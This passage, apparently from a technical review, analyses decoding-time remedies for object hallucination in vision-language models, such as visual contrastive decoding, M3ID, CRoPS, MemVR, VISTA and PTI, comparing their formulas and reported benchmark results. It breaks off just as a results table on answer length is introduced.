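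But amplification also changes what the model writes and how much. If PAI makes a model stop naming new objects after the first few sentences, late hallucinations will disappear even if the model uses the image no better. Song and colleagues do not report caption lengths, and they give recall only for the longest limit. Counting real and hallucinated objects separately in each part of the caption would show whether PAI removes mainly hallucinated objects late in the caption or real ones too.

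Amplifying attention to the image also reduces attention to the text, so the gain could come from the weaker influence of earlier words, as with merging text in the cache. To test this, researchers could give the model an unrelated picture late in the caption, amplify attention to it by the same amount, and check whether the hallucinated objects still become less likely. If they did, the reduced attention to the text would explain at least part of the gain.

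*Same Attention, Different Truths* found similar attention to the image for real and hallucinated objects in the layers where the image dominates. Amplification could therefore work by disrupting the prediction of uncertain words in general, without correcting any lack of attention.

Amplifying attention to the generated text instead of the image also lowers CHAIR. In *AdaIAT*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) found that models attend more to the generated text when naming real objects than when naming hallucinated ones. They therefore amplified that attention, which reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s by 35.8% and its CHAIR-i by 37.1%. In Song and colleagues' tests, PAI reduced the same scores by 37% and 35%. The generated text may carry visual information in its stored keys and values, so both methods could be helping the model use the image. But in any given head, raising the generated text's attention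 scores lowers the image's share. If that also reduces hallucinated objects by about a third, PAI's success does not show that a low image share caused them.

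## Trials of contrastive decoding against a distorted or missing image

Unlike amplification, which changes the attention weights inside the model, contrastive decoding corrects only the output scores. It runs the model a second time on a worse input, such as a distorted image or no image, to estimate what the model would write without good visual evidence, and subtracts those scores from the normal ones. PAI and HalTrapper each include a subtraction of this kind, but the methods in this section rely on it alone.

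### Subtracting the prediction from a noisy picture

The best-known version is visual contrastive decoding, or VCD, from Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. It first spoils the picture v with random noise, added in small steps:

$$v_t = \sqrt{1-\gamma}\; v_{t-1} + \sqrt{\gamma}\;\varepsilon_t$$

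Here ε_t is a fresh random draw for every pixel value. With γ at 0.1, the original picture keeps 59% of its strength after ten steps and 7% after fifty.

Adding noise to an image pushes the model towards what it would expect without the image. As Leng and colleagues added noise to a picture of a black banana among other fruit, the probability of "black" fell and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". With noisy MSCOCO photographs, models also hallucinated common objects more often, as well as objects that usually appear near a dining table.

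At every step, VCD runs the model on both pictures with the same instruction and the same text so far. It then combines the two sets of logits:

$$\text{score} = (1+a)\,\ell_{\text{normal}} - a\,\ell_{\text{reference}}$$

Leng and colleagues set a to 1, so the method doubles the logits computed with the original picture and subtracts the logits computed with the noisy one. It then discards implausible tokens, converts the remaining scores into probabilities and picks a token. Before the next step, it adds that token to the text accompanying each picture.

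### When the contrast helps and when it hurts

Suppose the picture shows a dog on a leash, with no frisbee, and the model is choosing between "leash" and "frisbee". The logits are invented, and a is 1.

| | Normal logit | Logit with noise | Drop | Score after contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, "leash" | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Case A, "frisbee" | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Case B, "leash" | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
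| Case B, "frisbee" | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

In case A, the model gives "frisbee" a higher score because dogs and frisbees often go together. Noise hides the leash but hardly affects that association, so the contrast corrects the error. In case B, the model misreads a pale patch of grass as a frisbee, while "leash" is easy to predict from the word "dog". Noise hides the patch, so the score for "frisbee" drops more than the score for "leash", and the contrast replaces the correct "leash" with a hallucinated "frisbee".

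To get the general condition, let g and h be the normal logits of the grounded word and its rival, and let g′ and h′ be their logits in the reference branch. After the contrast, the grounded word leads by

$$(1+a)(g-h) - a(g'-h') = (g-h) + a\big[(g-g') - (h-h')\big]$$

The term g − h is the grounded word's original lead over its rival. The square bracket is the drop in the grounded word's logit minus the drop in its rival's when the image gets worse, so the grounded word gains only if its logit drops more. To correct an error, a times the bracket must also exceed the rival's original lead. In case A, the bracket is 1.3 and the rival led by 0.2. In case B, the bracket is −0.9, which more than cancels the correct word's lead of 0.2.

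This condition does not refer to what is actually in the picture. The contrast favours words that depend on the image, which can include a wrong word that comes from misreading a patch of grass. *Same Attention, Different Truths* attributed about twice as many of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated objects to ambiguous regions as to context, so case B may not be rare. But noise can also make a misreading more likely, and then the subtraction would help.

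### The plausibility constraint

Subtraction can also promote absurd words. If "Tuesday" had a normal logit of −2 and a logit of −12 with the noisy picture, its score would be 2 × (−2) + 12, or 8, and it would beat both candidates in the example. VCD therefore considers only tokens y that satisfy

$$p_{\text{normal}}(y) \ge \beta \max_w p_{\text{normal}}(w)$$

With β at 0.1, a token remains a candidate if it is at least a tenth as probable as the most probable token. This means its logit must be within 2.3 of the highest, which excludes "Tuesday".

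The constraint also prevents the method from correcting confident hallucinations. If the top token has a probability above 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the model writes the top token whatever the reference branch predicts. When the model samples its words, the constraint can improve the output even without any subtraction, because it discards unlikely tokens.

### VCD's reported results

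Leng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, mostly on yes/no questions, and sampled answers with and without VCD. They claim gains of up to 7.4 points in F1 on POPE and 18% on the hallucination subset of MME, another yes/no benchmark.

Contrastive decoding raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE's random MSCOCO questions from 81.3 to 87.2, about the score that Yang and colleagues measured for the same model with plain greedy decoding. Nearly all of the gain came from finding more of the objects that were present, as recall rose from 72.8% to 83.3%.

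The adversarial questions are about objects that usually accompany the ones in the picture, so a correction for the language prior should help most there. Recall on these questions rose by the same amount, but precision fell from 83.1% to 79.5%. With 1,500 questions about absent objects, these figures imply that wrong "yes" answers increased from about 220 to about 320. The method worked as intended on InstructBLIP, where precision rose from 74.3% to 79.7% and recall hardly changed.

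To test longer answers, Leng and colleagues had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, rate the accuracy of responses on LLaVA-Bench on a ten-point scale. With contrastive decoding, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 3.2 to 4.2 and Qwen-VL's from 4.8 to 6.7. The set has only 24 images, and an overall rating does not show where in the text the errors disappeared.

### Disturbed instructions and missing image tokens

Later variants differ mainly in what they take away from the reference branch. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) keep the image intact and disturb the instruction, for instance by telling the model that it is a confused object detector. In InstructBLIP, the network that condenses the image into 32 tokens also takes the instruction as input, so the disturbance can change the image tokens as well as the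 text.

ICD subtracts λ times the disturbed logits from the normal logits and applies the same plausibility constraint as VCD. Under greedy decoding, λ = 0.5 gives the same choices as VCD's rule with a = 1, because VCD's scores are then twice ICD's and rank the tokens in the same order.

Wang and colleagues report that ICD raised InstructBLIP's F1 on the random MSCOCO questions from 80.4 to 85.6, compared with 83.7 for VCD. Their scores for ordinary decoding and VCD match Leng and colleagues' to the second decimal, so they probably copied those scores rather than testing the methods side by side. On MME's hallucination questions, they claim an average gain of 84.2 points over ordinary decoding for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4.

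The two groups' results conflict where both seem to have run VCD themselves. On MME's questions about whether an object exists, Leng and colleagues report that VCD raised InstructBLIP's score from 141 to 168, while Wang and colleagues report that it lowered the score from 135 to 123. The standard deviation across Leng and colleagues' runs was 12 to 14 points, so small advantages on this test are weak evidence of improvement.

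*Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) argues that noise added without regard to the image or the text may only make the model uncertain, without producing the hallucinations that contrastive decoding needs to subtract. Its method, SID, removes the most informative image tokens from the reference branch, keeping only those that receive the least attention from the newest token. *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025) adds that this selection happens in the early decoder layers. The reference branch then has a poor but real view of the scene, so its mistakes should resemble those of the normal branch.

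Favero and colleagues remove the whole image. Their method, M3ID, also changes the strength of the subtraction over the course of the response.

### The contrast in long captions

A subtraction of fixed strength corrects least late in a long caption, where hallucinated objects are most common. As visual dependence falls, the predictions with and without the image become more alike, so the drops of both words shrink, and so does the bracket in the condition. In case A, the bracket was 1.3. If removing the image late in the caption changed the gap between the two words by only 0.1, a weight of 1 could not overturn a lead of 0.2.

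Favero and colleagues found that after about 30 tokens in 5,000 captions by LLaVA, the most probable word with the image was usually also the most probable word without it. Contrastive decoding with a constant weight made the output depend more on the image at the start of the caption, but had a negligible effect by the middle.

They designed M3ID to compensate. They treat the normal log probabilities as a mixture of the predictions of an ideal model, which never forgets the image, and those of the model without the image:

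$$\ell_{\text{normal}} = \gamma_t\,\ell^{*} + (1-\gamma_t)\,\ell_{\text{no image}}, \qquad \gamma_t = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here t is the number of tokens written so far and λ is the assumed rate of forgetting. Solving for the ideal prediction gives

$$\ell^{*} = \ell_{\text{normal}} + \left(e^{\lambda t}-1\right)\left(\ell_{\text{normal}} - \ell_{\text{no image}}\right)$$

This is the VCD rule with a missing image and a weight that grows with t. The best λ in tests was 0.02, close to the 0.016 estimated from the measured decline in visual dependence. With λ = 0.02, the weight is 0.2 after 10 tokens, 1.7 after 50, 6.4 after 100 and 53.6 after 200. After 100 tokens, a bracketed term of 0.1 adds 0.64 to a token's score, which can overturn a lead of 0.2.

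Such a large weight also magnifies accidental differences between the branches. M3ID limits this effect by applying the correction only when the model is uncertain. In the best setting, this means that its most probable token has a probability below 30%.

The results for LLaVA's smaller version include short captions and detailed ones, which were about twice as long:

| Method | CHAIR-i, short | CHAIR-s, short | Recall, short | CHAIR-i, detailed | CHAIR-s, detailed | Recall, detailed |
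|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 8.1% | 17.5% | 53.3% | 10.1% | 35.6% | 71.1% |
| Contrast with fixed weight | 6.3% | 14.8% | 55.2% | 10.1% | 33.7% | 69.9% |
| M3ID | 5.9% | 13.8% | 55.1% | 8.8% | 28.8% | 67.4% |

The fixed weight worked almost as well as M3ID in short captions but did not improve CHAIR-i in detailed ones, as we would expect if the branches converge. M3ID did improve CHAIR-i in detailed captions, but it also led the model to name fewer real objects. In the larger LLaVA, the two methods were close even in detailed captions. CHAIR-i was 8.1% with the fixed weight and 7.8% with M3ID, a difference smaller than the variation between sampling runs.

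M3ID's benefit did not clearly grow with caption length. In the smaller model, it lowered CHAIR-i by 2.2 points in short captions and 1.3 in detailed ones. Increasing the contrast's weight during generation seems to slow the decline in its effect but not fully prevent it.

Favero and colleagues' headline claims are that, on the larger model, M3ID reduced hallucinated objects in captions by about 25% and improved accuracy on POPE by a relative 21%. They also report that M3ID removed all hallucinations from 18% of captions and introduced them into only 2.4% that had none. These two figures are approximate because they come from a breakdown in which 23.4% of the ordinary captions contain a hallucination, whereas the main results give 18.5%.

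The M3ID paper's examples of overcompensation are real instances of case B. When the correction was too strong, M3ID described a dog on a leash but left out the man with it, because the text alone made "man" likely. In short captions, raising λ from 0.02 to 0.1 lowered M3ID's object recall from 55.0% to 45.5% and raised its CHAIR-i from 5.8% to 7.2%.

### Removing text from the reference branch

Anand and colleagues address the convergence by making the reference branch worse. Their method, CRoPS, uses two such branches. One follows SID and keeps all the text but only the least-attended image tokens. The other has no image and also loses the text tokens that receive the most attention in an early layer. The scores are

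$$\ell = (1+a_1+a_2)\,\ell_{\text{normal}} - a_1\,\ell_{\text{poor image}} - a_2\,\ell_{\text{poor text}}, \qquad a_2 = e^{0.02t}-1$$

The weight a₁ stays at 1, while a₂ grows as in M3ID and exceeds 1 after about 35 tokens. By the paper's formula, the branch with poor text keeps only 10 text tokens at the start, about 13 after 100 generated tokens and about 22 after 500.

Anand and colleagues compared the methods on MSCOCO captions, using sampling and the same prompt for every method. Each cell gives CHAIR-s, then CHAIR-i, in percent.

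| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.0 / 17.0 | 37.4 / 8.9 | 33.2 / 8.0 |
| VCD | 53.3 / 15.3 | 36.4 / 8.8 | 29.0 / 7.8 |
| ICD | 52.5 / 14.6 | 36.6 / 9.4 | 28.0 / 7.9 |
| SID | 48.9 / 13.0 | 37.0 / 10.7 | 30.6 / 8.1 |
| M3ID | 47.1 / 12.8 | 36.1 / 9.8 | 28.8 / 7.3 |
| CRoPS | 39.5 / 10.2 | 33.2 / 8.1 | 26.9 / 6.9 |

CRoPS had the lowest scores of these methods in all three models, and its object recall stayed within 1.3 points of ordinary sampling. On AMBER, it reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucination from 44.3% to 29.3%, while M3ID reduced it to 40.0%. CRoPS used the same settings for every model and benchmark, so the result is more convincing than if it had been tuned separately for each.

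The older methods were much less effective. On LLaVA-NeXT, ICD, SID and M3ID all raised CHAIR-i. On LLaVA-1.5, ordinary beam search, which uses no contrast, scored 50.7% on CHAIR-s, better than VCD and ICD.

It is less clear why CRoPS works. Its reference branch, which has some text tokens deleted, stays far from the normal prediction as the response grows, but the grounded word's score must also drop more in that branch than its rival's. When the reference branch includes "dog", it predicts "frisbee", and the subtraction penalises that word. If "dog" is deleted, "frisbee" also becomes less likely in that branch, and the contrast may reward a word that only the text suggested. Perhaps a branch with so little context falls back on common words, so the subtraction mainly penalises frequent objects.

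In the paper's ablations on LLaVA-1.5, subtracting a branch without the image gave a CHAIR-s of 45.4%, and removing important text from that branch lowered it to 43.2%. Adding the SID branch lowered it to 39.5%. Combining SID with M3ID instead gave 45.1%, so removing text lowered CHAIR-s more when the SID branch was also present.

The choice of text tokens also matters, since removing the same number at random gave 50.7%. Anand and colleagues describe this choice inconsistently. In their method section, they describe keeping the least important text tokens, but in discussing the ablation, they credit the removal of the least important ones.

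These scores cover whole captions, so they do not show whether CRoPS prevents more errors late in the text. Near the end of the snowy valley description, SID added a horse and M3ID added a cow, while CRoPS added no animal, but this is only one example.

### A weight for every token

M3ID's weight depends only on the number of tokens written. Ren and colleagues instead set it anew at each token, according to how similar the predictions with and without the image are. Their method, NoLan, also uses a reference branch without the image. If D is the average of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences between the predictions, one in each direction, the weight is

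$$a = 0.8\left(1 + \tanh\frac{1}{D}\right)$$

The weight is close to 1.6 when the predictions nearly agree and approaches 0.8 when they are far apart. In Ren and colleagues' example, a picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, but LLaVA-1.5 writes "seven" with or without the image. The reference branch also gives "seven" a higher probability than "six", so the subtraction reduces the advantage of "seven".

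In practice the weight may vary little. For LLaVA-1.5's answers on POPE, the average divergences correspond to a D of 0.37 for answers with hallucinations and 0.89 for the others. Putting these averages into the formula gives weights of 1.59 and 1.45.

NoLan also cannot solve the problem of long captions, because the weight on its correction is capped at 1.6. As the predictions with and without the image converge, the difference between them goes to zero, and so does the correction. Ren and colleagues claim accuracy gains on POPE of up to 6.45 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 7.21 for Qwen-VL, but POPE's answers are too short to show whether the correction vanishes in long captions.

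### Masking the main objects

*Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) follows the same procedure as VCD but masks the most prominent parts of the picture, rather than adding noise evenly across it. It finds these parts with DINO, a vision network trained without labels, whose attention tends to follow the outlines of objects. The method averages the attention over the heads of DINO's last layer, ranks the parts of the picture by this average, and replaces the highest-ranked 80% of the area with the picture's mean colour.

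By the condition for a helpful contrast, this should sharply lower the logits for the names of prominent objects in the reference branch. It could also help in case B if the mask leaves the misread patch of grass visible, because "frisbee" would keep its high logit in that branch. For the same reason, it could penalise a small real object in the background.

On POPE's random questions, LLaVA-1.5's F1 rose from 83.2 to 88.5, compared with 86.5 for VCD. On the adversarial questions, it rose from 77.4 to 82.0, compared with 79.9 for VCD. Qwen-VL's F1 rose less, by 2.4 and 2.0 points over ordinary decoding.

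Mask size had little effect. In LLaVA-1.5, F1 on the random MSCOCO questions was 90.0 with 20% of the image covered and 90.5 with 80% covered. Either the most prominent fifth of the image contains most of the useful evidence, or it doesn't matter exactly which region is covered. Testing random masks of the same size would show which explanation is right.

Chen and colleagues also compare two descriptions of a painting of a dog dressed like the Mona Lisa. Ordinary decoding added two more dogs and two people, and their method added none. But their method's description was less than half as long and ended before the background, where the false objects had appeared.

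### The cost of the reference branch

VCD, ICD, SID, M3ID and NoLan need two forward passes for each token, one for the normal branch and one for the reference branch, while CRoPS needs three. Masking with DINO adds one pass per image to VCD's two per token, and the result can be stored and reused.

Anand and colleagues timed several methods on the same captioning task with LLaVA-1.5, on one type of graphics processor:

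| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 215 s | 15.7 GB |
| SID | 510 s | 16.6 GB |
| Beam search with five beams | 531 s | 16.7 GB |
| VCD | 550 s | 17.9 GB |
| CRoPS | 652 s | 16.9 GB |
| OPERA | 1,947 s | 21.9 GB |

CRoPS takes only 19% longer than VCD despite its extra pass, because the branch with no image and few words has little to process. Favero and colleagues suggest running the branches in one batch, which would save time but use more memory.

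## Trials of supplying image information again during generation

Amplification and contrastive decoding both use the image tokens that the model received before it began to write. Other remedies supply image information again during generation, for instance by feeding image tokens into a later layer. The rationale for these methods is that the model either lacks visual information when it makes an error or has it but doesn't use it. The second seems more likely, because the image's stored keys and values do not change while the model writes a caption.

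### Real objects among the candidates

Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, examined the words a model could have written instead of a hallucinated object. They had Qwen2.5-VL describe 500 MSCOCO photographs with greedy decoding. It named absent objects at 190 decoding steps in 176 captions. At 63.2% of these steps, the top 50 candidate tokens included at least one object that was in the picture. At 95.8%, the top 500 did, which is 0.33% of the 151,665-token vocabulary.

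The 63.2% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Any real object counts, including one the caption has already mentioned, and most photographs contain several. When a model is about to name something in a street, "car" is a likely candidate even without the picture. The baseline would be how often absent objects that the model did not write were also in the top 50.

Cho and Kim also compared the scores of real and absent objects with and without the image, keeping the caption the same. At each step they took the highest-scoring object of each kind, then averaged over steps:

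| | Real object | Absent object |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, with the image | 24.5 | 20.2 |
| All tokens, without the image | 21.8 | 22.7 |
| Hallucinated steps, with the image | 32.0 | 36.4 |
| Hallucinated steps, without the image | 30.3 | 35.2 |

They describe these values as probabilities, but the values are more likely logits. If they were percentages, two object names would account for 45% of the probability at an average token, even though most tokens don't name an object.

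Over all tokens, the image raised the scores of real objects and lowered those of absent ones. At the hallucinated steps it raised both, by 1.7 for real objects and 1.2 for absent ones, so it still slightly favoured the real objects. The increase for absent objects is what we would expect if some errors come from misreading the image. If the values are logits, the absent object's average lead of 4.4 made it about 85 times as probable as the highest-scoring real one.

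### Adding the word scores of an image token

Cho and Kim's method, ReVisiT, uses the logit lens to turn image tokens into word scores. Over the full vocabulary, only 2.0% of 173,173 image tokens had an object present in the image as their top word. Restricting the choice to 176 object words raised the figure to 40.4%. An image with three kinds of annotated object would have about eight matching words in that list, so chance would give about 5%.

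At each step, ReVisiT keeps the tokens whose probability is above a set fraction of the highest, as in a plausibility constraint. It then compares the model's distribution over these candidates with the distribution decoded from each image token, and selects the image token with the most similar one. Finally, it adds the two log probabilities:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p_{\text{normal}}(y) + \log p_{\text{image token}}(y)$$

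Suppose the model gives "person" 0.5, "mountain" 0.4 and "painting" 0.1, while the selected image token gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.15, 0.24 and 0.01, so the model writes "mountain".

Choosing the most similar image token limits what ReVisiT can correct. If the two distributions were identical, multiplying them would square every probability and leave the order of the words unchanged. The method can change the top word only when even the closest image token ranks a different word first. It would reinforce a hallucinated "handbag" if the chosen token came from a misread patch that also decodes to "handbag".

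ReVisiT nevertheless needs its similarity rule. On Qwen2.5-VL's captions, F1 for the named objects was 81.2 when ReVisiT used the most similar image token and 17.6 when it used a random one. F1 fell to 1.5 when ReVisiT used the full vocabulary instead of the plausible candidates.

### Image tokens as memory entries

MemVR, first released in 2024, adds the image inside the decoder. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice Before You Answer*, use the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every token separately after attention. We can write this block as a memory with D entries, each with a key k and a value v:

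$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here x is the token's current vector and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The block adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match x. These keys and values are learned weights, so they are the same for every picture. MemVR adds the image tokens z_j as temporary entries, each serving as both key and value:

$$\text{FFN}'(x) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{FFN}(x) + \alpha \sum_j \phi(x \cdot z_j)\, z_j$$

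The added sum has no softmax, so the caption's words do not compete with the image tokens in it. But the model was not trained to match a middle-layer vector with image tokens taken straight from the projector, so the largest products may not belong to the most relevant parts of the image.

MemVR acts at most once per generated token. It applies the logit lens to each layer in turn and computes the uncertainty of the resulting word distribution:

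$$u = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

N is the size of the vocabulary, so u ranges from 0, when the prediction is certain, to 1, when all tokens are equally likely. At the first layer where u exceeds 0.75, MemVR adds the image tokens to the next layer's feed-forward block. For LLaVA-1.5, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a u of 0.75 means the same uncertainty as an even choice among about 2,400 tokens.

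Early layers often give diffuse predictions, and Zou and colleagues found that even easy words became certain only from the middle layers. The trigger may therefore fire for most words and mainly determine which layer receives the image. On MME, the dynamic trigger raised LLaVA-1.5's total score from 1,864.7 to 1,896.7. Supplying the image at the best fixed layer raised it to 1,889.2, so most of the gain did not require a dynamic trigger.

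Adding image information helped on MME when the amount added, α, was between 5% and 35%, but higher values did harm. In some cases of recognising celebrities, scenes and landmarks, the added tokens disrupted answers that the ordinary model had got right.

### Selecting parts of the picture

MemVR adds every image token, including those from the background. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Carefully*, argue that this distracts the model, and they add only selected parts. Their method crops the picture into patches, encodes each separately, and compares each patch with the original image by optimal transport. This matches the tokens of one set to those of the other at the lowest total cost:

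$$d = \min_T \sum_{k,n} T_{kn}\,\big(1 - \cos(z_k, \hat z_n)\big)$$

T_kn is the amount of weight moved from image token k to patch token n, and the cost is low when their vectors point in similar directions. Patches whose distance is below a threshold go into the feed-forward blocks. The method also drops tokens close to the average as redundant.

Optimal transport doesn't always separate two patches with different costs more strongly than the plain average of the costs, contrary to what Zhu and colleagues claim. Suppose an image has two unrelated tokens, and one patch contains only copies of the first while another contains only copies of the second. Both patches then have a distance of 0.5 under either measure, although their individual costs differ. A low distance also means that a patch resembles the whole image, which may not favour a small object in a corner.

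### A vector that represents the image

*The Hidden Life of Tokens* (Li, Shi and colleagues, ICML 2025) introduced VISTA, which adds a summary of the image's effect instead of image tokens. The method is based on how word rankings changed as LLaVA-1.5 captioned 500 MSCOCO images. GPT-4o sorted the words into correctly written words, hallucinated words, and words for things visible in the image but never mentioned. As the captions went on, correct words fell in the logit-lens rankings and hallucinated words rose.

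The order in which the model names objects could produce much of this trend. Once the model has written "car", it is less likely to write it again, so the word's rank falls. Hallucinated words tend to come late, so their ranks should rise late. This problem doesn't affect words for visible objects that the model never named, and their average rank stayed around 5,000 out of 32,000 throughout. This suggests that the model retained some information about those objects.

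To build the steering vector, VISTA runs the prompt once with the image and once without it. The difference between the last token's vectors in the two runs gives a direction v for each layer. During generation, VISTA adds this direction to the vector h of every new token:

$$\tilde h_t^{\,l} = h_t^{\,l} + \lambda v^{\,l}$$

It then rescales the result to its original length. The direction v does not depend on the caption, so additional text cannot dilute it. But this also means v cannot supply new details from the image as they are needed, and the model gets the same adjustment when it has to identify the object beside the car as when it writes "of".

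VISTA also mixes the final logits with the average logits of the five preceding layers, at weights of 0.7 and 0.3. This can change the output without supplying image information, so VISTA's overall results do not isolate the effect of the steering vector.

### Changing the cache before the first word

Prefill-time intervention (PTI) acts only once, after the model has processed the prompt and before it generates anything. Zhang and colleagues took 100 MSCOCO examples and ran the model on each picture with only the objects visible, then with only the background. They averaged the differences in the stored keys and values to get one key direction and one value direction per layer. PTI adds these directions to the cached keys and values of all the image tokens. It makes a similar change to the last text token, using directions from object words and other words in captions.

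The attention formula shows what this does. Before PTI's final rescaling, adding the same direction s_K to every image key raises every image token's score by the same amount for a given query q. It therefore multiplies all their exponentials by

$$c = e^{\lambda_K\, q \cdot s_K/\sqrt d}$$

This amplifies the image uniformly, with a strength that depends on the query. Adding s_V to every image value changes the head's output by λ_V S s_V, where S is the share of attention on the image, so the value edit has less effect as that share falls.

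PTI changes how the model reads the image information already in the cache. It adds no information about the particular picture, because it uses the same directions for every picture. In LLaVA-1.5, editing the keys slowed the decline in attention to the image, and the relative increase in attention grew during the response.

### A separate attention pathway

Persistent Visual Memory, or PVM, is a trained module that Huang and colleagues added to Qwen3-VL. In the eight-billion-parameter version, it runs beside the feed-forward blocks of layers 8, 16 and 24. The module compresses the current token's vector and the original image vectors to 512 numbers each. The token then attends to the image vectors alone, and the module expands the result and adds it to the layer's output:

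$$y = x + \text{FFN}(x) + \lambda h_{\text{image}}$$

The gate λ is a single learned number that starts at zero, so the module does not disturb the model before training.

Unlike in ordinary attention, the softmax denominator in the module contains only image tokens:

$$b_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{m \in \text{image}} e^{z_m}}$$

Suppose the image's exponentials sum to 10, and a car accounts for 2 of that. If the text's sum grows from 10 to 90, ordinary attention to the car falls from 2/20 (10%) to 2/100 (2%). In the module, attention to the car stays at 2/10 (20%) however long the text becomes. The module divides its attention only among image tokens, so the 1/t law does not apply to it.

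Huang and colleagues' proof again assumes a fixed query. In practice, the query comes from layers where dilution still occurs, and a poor query could make the module attend to the wrong region of the image, even though all of the module's attention goes to the image.

The module was first trained on 526,000 examples with the rest of the model frozen. The language model and the module were then trained together by reinforcement learning on 3,600 reasoning questions. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 66.7% to 71.5%. The same training raised the score to 68.3% without the module and to 69.0% with an equally large module that had no access to the image, so access to the image accounts for about 2.5 of the 4.8 points gained.

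### Timing and cost

| Method | When it acts | What it adds | Training | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVisiT | At every token's output | Word scores from one image token | None | 0.6% to 2.0% |
| MemVR | At most once per token, after an uncertain layer | All image tokens | None | 4% |
| Patch selection | In the feed-forward blocks | Selected image patches | None | Depends on the patches |
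| VISTA | At every token, in all layers | A fixed vector for the image | None | 34% to 64% |
| PTI | Once, before generation | Fixed directions in the cache | None, but needs annotated examples | 0% to 2% |
| PVM | At every text token, in three layers | The result of separate attention to the image | Two stages | 5% |

These times come from different models and processors, so small differences mean little. VISTA's figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who were testing a competing method. Still, all six methods avoid the complete second run for every token that made VCD take about twice as long as ordinary decoding in the same tests.

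### Results on yes/no questions

POPE's answers are one word long, so a better score cannot show that a remedy reversed a decline in attention. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's average F1 over the random, popular and adversarial questions.

| Method | Images | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReVisiT | Three collections | 82.4 to 83.5 |
| MemVR | MSCOCO | 79.3 to 85.9 |
| Patch selection | MSCOCO | 79.1 to 86.1 |
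| VISTA, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | MSCOCO | 81.2 to 82.0 |
| PTI | MSCOCO | 81.2 to 82.9 |

The two largest gains were measured against the two lowest baselines. MemVR scored 87.3 on the random questions and 84.3 on the adversarial ones, almost exactly what Yang and colleagues measured for the unmodified model with greedy decoding. Patch selection scored 88.2 and 83.6. Little of either gain would remain against a greedy baseline.

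VISTA may mainly have made the model answer "yes" more often. On the adversarial questions, it raised F1 by 0.9 points but accuracy by only 0.1, so it found more of the real objects but also wrongly accepted more absent ones. ReVisiT does not have this problem in LLaVA-1.5, where precision rose from 74.5% to 78.0%, but its gains in newer models were only 0.4 points in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.1 in InternVL3.

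MemVR also did little to improve a newer model's scores on other question benchmarks. When Huang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-VL, the average score over their eight benchmarks fell from 66.7% to 66.5%.

### Results on long descriptions

The ranking is quite different for captions. Each row shows LLaVA-1.5's scores without and with the method, as its developers measured them.

| Method | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i |
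|---|---|---|
| ReVisiT | 53.8% to 50.6% | 14.7% to 13.4% |
| MemVR | 50.0% to 46.6% | 15.4% to 13.0% |
| VISTA | 46.4% to 20.4% | 12.1% to 6.9% |
| PTI | 47.4% to 15.4% | 13.7% to 5.4% |

VISTA and PTI more than halved CHAIR-s but had little effect on POPE. MemVR had a large effect on POPE but only a small one on CHAIR-s. A method's success on yes/no questions is therefore a poor guide to its effect on long descriptions.

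The smaller reductions did not come from leaving out real objects. MemVR raised object recall from 77.1% to 80.8%, with almost no change in length. ReVisiT raised F1 in all three models that Cho and Kim tested in detail. It also lowered CHAIR-s from 35.2% to 29.8% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 29.4% to 27.6% in InternVL3. The InternVL3 difference is nine captions out of 500, so it could be due to chance.

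PTI achieved a much larger reduction, but F1 fell from 75.3 to 72.7. Editing only the image tokens gave an F1 of 70.3, and also editing the last text token recovered some of the loss. At the highest strengths, F1 dropped further and the captions became much shorter. On the AMBER benchmark, PTI also lowered the share of hallucinated mentions in descriptions from 6.1% to 3.8%.

In *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, Li and colleagues report that VISTA reduced hallucination by an average of about 40% across four models. Zhang and colleagues report scores for VISTA in LLaVA-1.5 that match Li's to the decimal, under both greedy decoding and beam search. They say they reproduced their baselines, but the exact match makes it doubtful that this is independent confirmation. In Qwen-VL, which Li and colleagues had not tested, VISTA hardly changed CHAIR-s and raised CHAIR-i from 12.0% to 16.8%.

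Zhang and colleagues also argue that VISTA makes the remaining errors worse, because a larger proportion of them follow from earlier errors. But that proportion can rise even when the number of such errors falls. For example, if a model's total errors drop from ten to five, and those that follow from earlier errors drop from four to three, the proportion rises from 40% to 60%.

A remedy for fading attention should help more in longer captions, and the evidence that MemVR does so is weak. Zhu and colleagues limited captions to 64 tokens and found that MemVR lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s by only 0.4 points, from 22.0% to 21.6%, and did not change it in Qwen-VL or GLM-4V. Zou and colleagues found a drop of 3.4 points in longer captions, but the two groups' setups may differ in other ways. Patch selection lowered CHAIR-s from 22.0% to 18.4% at the 64-token limit, so at least some of its benefit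 comes early in a caption.

PVM compares lengths more directly, but it uses mathematical problems with diagrams and does not count hallucinated objects. Huang and colleagues had Google's Gemini-3-Flash rate the problems' difficulty, then grouped answers to similarly difficult problems by length. The table shows the gain in accuracy over the original Qwen3-VL, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

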